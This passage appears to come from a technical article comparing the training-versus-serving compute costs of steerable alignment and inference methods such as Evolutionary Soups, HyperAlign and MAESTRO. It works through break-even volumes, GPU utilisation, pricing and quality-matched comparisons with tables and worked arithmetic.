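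| Beaver | 25 + 30 = 55 | 5 + 10v | 5.0 vectors | 55 and 115 (11 vectors) |
| Summary | 50 + 120 = 170 | 5 + 15v | 11.0 vectors | 170 and 320 (21 vectors) |
| Assistant | 77 + 200 = 277 | 5 + 24v | 11.3 vectors | 277 and 509 (21 vectors) |

Evolutionary Soups therefore takes less compute to train than separate models when there are at least six preferences on Beaver, or at least twelve on the other two tasks. A company that offers three fixed settings would spend less on three separate models, but the evolved experts would be cheaper if it lets users move a slider.

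If the experts and the fine-tuned starting model already exist, the break-even points fall to 3, 8 and 8.3 vectors. If the reported search hours cover all three random seeds, one search takes a third of those hours, and the break-even points are 3, 5.7 and 5.8 vectors. Rewarded Soups breaks even with MORLHF at exactly m vectors.

Serving hardly changes this result. Two of Kong and colleagues' experts add 3.2% to the arithmetic of each request. On a B200 running at 39% of its peak rate, that extra arithmetic would take about 860 million requests of 500 tokens to use up the 60 hours saved on Beaver at 11 vectors. Even if software overhead made the adapters take 20 times as long as their arithmetic alone, it would take 43 million requests to use up the saving.

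### Break-even by number of requests

The clearest published example of using more computing in training to reduce computing in serving comes from image generation. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) studies models that start from random noise and remove it in steps. Two existing methods, FreeDoM and DyMO, need no training, but they are slow because at each step they compute how to change the unfinished image so that a reward model will score it higher. HyperAlign instead trains a network once to predict a suitable adapter from the prompt and the unfinished image.

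For 1,000 prompts with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, the paper reports a total of 8.83 hours for HyperAlign, 66 for FreeDoM and 83 for DyMO. HyperAlign's total consists of 8 hours of training and 3 seconds per image. These totals imply that HyperAlign breaks even with FreeDoM after

8 ÷ [(66 − 0.83) ÷ 1,000] = 123 images

But the comparison appears to mix two base models. The totals of 66 and 83 hours correspond to 240 and 300 seconds per image, which are the times the paper reports for FLUX, a slower model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FreeDoM takes 120 seconds and DyMO 162. With matching times, the results are:

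| Base model | HyperAlign training | HyperAlign, per image | Break-even with FreeDoM | Break-even with DyMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 H100-hours | 3 s | 246 images | 181 images |
| FLUX | 12 H100-hours | 16 s | 193 images | 152 images |

The correction doubles the first break-even volume but leaves the conclusion intact, since a service would produce 246 images very quickly.

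These figures use the fastest version of HyperAlign, which predicts one adapter per image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored higher than FreeDoM on all five quality measures but lower than DyMO on three. A version that predicts a new adapter at every step takes 5 seconds per image and scored higher than DyMO on four of the five. It breaks even with DyMO after 183 images, so matching DyMO's quality takes almost no extra computing.

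Over a longer period, the 5-second version can become the more expensive choice. DanceGRPO, which fine-tunes the image model itself, runs at the original 3 seconds per image but takes 216 GPU-hours to train. If those hours refer to the same base model and GPU, DanceGRPO makes up the difference after

208 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 374,000 images

The paper rounds times to whole seconds, so the true figure could be anywhere from 250,000 to 750,000. Compared with DanceGRPO, the 3-second version of HyperAlign has no break-even point, because it needs less compute to train and takes the same time per image.

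### A language-model example

The same calculation works for MAESTRO and reward-guided decoding. Suppose that a developer wants to steer LLaMA-2 7B between helpfulness and harmlessness on an A100. Training MAESTRO takes 8.95 A100-hours, by Lee and colleagues' measurement. The alternative is a ready-made 7B guide that runs once per token. Reading its weights takes 6.7 milliseconds, or 2.02 seconds for a 300-token answer. If the server handles four requests at a time, they share each read, so the guide adds 0.51 GPU-seconds per request. The break-even volume is

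8.95 × 3,600 ÷ 0.51 = 63,000 requests

This calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers, which may be wrong because the published tests of MAESTRO do not include a guide model. It also compares a measured training time with a theoretical minimum serving time. If the guide takes three times the minimum, as real systems often do, MAESTRO breaks even after 21,000 requests.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column shows which method is cheaper for a service that expects 100,000 requests before it changes its model.

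| Assumption changed | Break-even volume | Cheaper at 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,000 | MAESTRO |
| One request at a time | 16,000 | MAESTRO |
| 64 requests at a time | 475,000 | Guide |
| 3,000-token answers | 5,000 | MAESTRO |
| 1.1B guide | 390,000 | Guide |
| Three training runs, two of them for tuning | 190,000 | Guide |
| New base model after every 50,000 requests | 63,000 for each model | Guide |
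| Developer also trains two 7B guides | None | MAESTRO |

**GPU utilisation.** When the GPU processes 64 requests at a time, the guide adds only 0.07 GPU-seconds per request, more than half of it for reading the prompt and the cache. MAESTRO's own overhead then starts to matter. Its instructions add roughly 100 tokens to every prompt, or about 0.01 GPU-seconds, which moves the break-even volume to about 580,000.

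**Answer length.** A guide's computation grows slightly faster than the length of the answer, because each new token has to read a longer cache, so long answers favour training. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, but many of these may be unnecessary. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) found that in correct solutions, models first reached the right answer about a third of the way through on average. Its method labels each reasoning step and stops the model when it moves from building an answer to checking it. This removed 20% to 50% of the tokens with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, though harder problems needed a more cautious threshold. The stopping rule was applied to finished texts, so the study measured saved tokens, not saved time. Cutting tokens by that much would raise the break-even volume for 3,000-token answers from 5,000 to between about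 6,000 and 11,000.

**Small guides.** The table's break-even volume of 390,000 requests assumes that a 1.1B guide runs in its minimum time. In the tests of PARM on an A40, such a guide appeared to take almost three times its minimum. The same delay here would lower the break-even volume to about 140,000, still above the 100,000 requests in the example.

**Training the guide.** The base case counts no compute for training the guide. Training two 7B guides, one per objective, would take about 15 A100-hours, compared with about 11 for MAESTRO and two small reward models. The guides would then use more compute than MAESTRO both before deployment and on every request.

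### How often the model changes

A trained method must handle enough requests to offset the computation used in training before the developer replaces it. If the break-even volume is 63,000 requests, a service with 10,000 requests a day reaches it in about six days, while one with 1,000 a day needs two months. The second service never breaks even if it moves to a new base model every month. A guide may not need replacing if the new base model is compatible with it.

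New objectives do not always require retraining. Lee and colleagues tested a trained MAESTRO model on a different pair of objectives, changing only the instructions in the prompt. Its trade-offs spanned a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same instructions. Both pairs included helpfulness, so an entirely new set of objectives would be a harder test. A developer can try the new prompt first and retrain only if the results are poor.

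### Idle memory at low traffic

At low traffic, the GPU-seconds spent on requests can matter less than the hours a model sits in memory. A 7B guide takes up 13.5 GB of an A100's 80 GB. How much this costs depends on what else the developer could do with the space:

- If the GPU would otherwise be partly empty and idle, the guide costs nothing extra. The developer pays for the same hours either way, and training MAESTRO never pays for itself.
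- If other models could use the space, the guide's share of the GPU is 17%, or about four GPU-hours a day. MAESTRO's training pays for itself in 2.2 days, even if no requests arrive.
- If the guide forces the developer to rent a second A100, that GPU uses up 8.95 GPU-hours in the first nine hours.

The guide needs only 0.14 GPU-hours a day to process 1,000 requests, so memory determines the outcome in the last two cases. The same is true of MORLHF's separate models, most of which would be idle at any moment.

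### From GPU-hours to money

At an illustrative price of $2 per A100-hour, training in the MAESTRO example costs $17.90, and the guide adds $0.28 per thousand requests. After a million requests, the guide has cost $283. The difference between that and the training cost is less than many companies pay for a day of an engineer's work, so the simpler system may be cheaper overall at this scale. At a billion requests, the guide costs $283,000, and the choice of method affects the total cost much more than the engineer's time does.

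Developers who use models through a provider pay per token, and the price already covers the provider's idle hardware. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) calculated a break-even volume in dollars for such developers. In their system, an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first solves a set of tasks, and its solutions are stored. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then handles new tasks with similar solutions in its prompt. It proposes three actions at each step, and if these differ, the expensive model decides.

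The first benchmark, ALFWorld, has simulated household tasks. At October 2025 prices, the 500 stored solutions cost $29.50, and the system reduced the cost per task from $0.059 to $0.024, so it broke even after 843 tasks. On AppWorld, where the model must operate apps through code, the stored solutions cost $86.73 and each task cost $0.42 less, so the system broke even after 207 tasks.

Price changes affect the break-even volumes only if the two models' prices change by different proportions. If both prices halved, the break-even volumes would stay the same. If only the expensive model's price halved, the stored solutions would cost less, but the saving per task on ALFWorld would fall from 3.5 cents to 0.6 cents, and the break-even volume would rise to about 2,400 tasks.

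### Comparing costs at equal quality

A break-even volume is meaningful only if the two methods do the job equally well. On ALFWorld, the cheaper system solved 96% of the tasks and the expensive model alone solved 89%, so the comparison is fair to the expensive model. On AppWorld, the cheaper system solved 66% and the expensive model solved 83%, so part of the $0.42 saving comes from doing worse work.

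Sarukkai and colleagues also tested a version that sends the hardest AppWorld tasks directly to the expensive model. It solved 78% of all tasks, still five points below the expensive model, at 71% of that model's cost. The saving falls to $0.17 per task, and the break-even volume rises from 207 tasks to about 510. This version also relies on difficulty labels that people assigned.

Most methods have a setting that trades cost for quality, such as the number of samples, the size of the guide or the length of training. Plotting quality against cost for several settings shows a developer how much quality a given cost allows and how much a given quality costs. At the same cost, Sarukkai and colleagues' system solved 28 percentage points more AppWorld tasks than choosing between the two models at random, and it cost half as much at the same success rate.

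The number of samples planned for deployment can also change which model is best to train. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, fine-tuned a 7B model on mathematics problems with a loss that puts less weight on problems the model would probably solve within N attempts anyway. The method adds no training computation. The table shows how often at least one of the sampled answers was correct:

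| Training | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.8% | 37.9% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| For 16 samples | 14.5% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| For 64 samples | 13.5% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

Training for 16 samples reaches 59.8% with half as many samples as standard fine-tuning needs. Standard fine-tuning does better with one sample, though standard errors of about two points make small differences uncertain. These figures assume a reliable way to recognise the correct answer. A reward model that makes mistakes would recover only part of the gain.

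Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe how best to divide computation between training and serving as an open question. They analysed a simple regression model that draws k answers and uses a reward to choose among them. With a perfect reward and many samples, the error falls in proportion to 1/k². In some conditions, sampling more answers then reduces the error more effectively than collecting more training data, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. With a poor reward, the error rises beyond a certain k, as Huang and colleagues also found for best-of-n. A developer's choice also depends on traffic, because training data is collected once, while every extra sample adds computation to each request.

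### When methods cover different trade-offs

Steerable methods may do well on different parts of the Pareto front, so "equal quality" needs a definition. Lee and colleagues used several measures on a task that balances a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the original text. For the average reward, they weighted the objectives by each preference vector and averaged the results. The last column gives the weighted score for the vector on which a method scores lowest.

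| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Worst-served preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 |

Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest average. A wide front raises a method's hypervolume even if the method doesn't give users the part of the front they asked for. Hypervolume also depends on a reference point. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below the worst result of any compared method, while Kong and colleagues use a fixed point on a normalised scale, so readers can't compare hypervolumes between the two papers.

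The average weighted reward is usually more useful for comparing costs if the developer weights each preference vector by its expected share of requests. A minimum score for the worst-served preference can rule out methods that fail some users. The developer can then compare the total costs of the methods that reach the required level. A method that cannot reach that level at any setting has no break-even volume.

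Quality should also be measured with a tool that wasn't used in training. When Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply. Rewards-in-Context has the lowest training total in Kong and colleagues' table, so a comparison based on the original reward models could overstate the quality it achieves for that compute.

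A developer can also combine methods where their fronts differ. On the Assistant task, MORLHF reached a higher average score than Evolutionary Soups, which can only mix its existing experts. If most of the traffic uses one preference, the developer could train a single MORLHF model for it and serve the rest with the evolved experts. By Kong and colleagues' figures, that takes 301 B200-hours (277 for the experts and 24 for the MORLHF model), compared with 509 for a separate MORLHF model for each of the 21 preferences.
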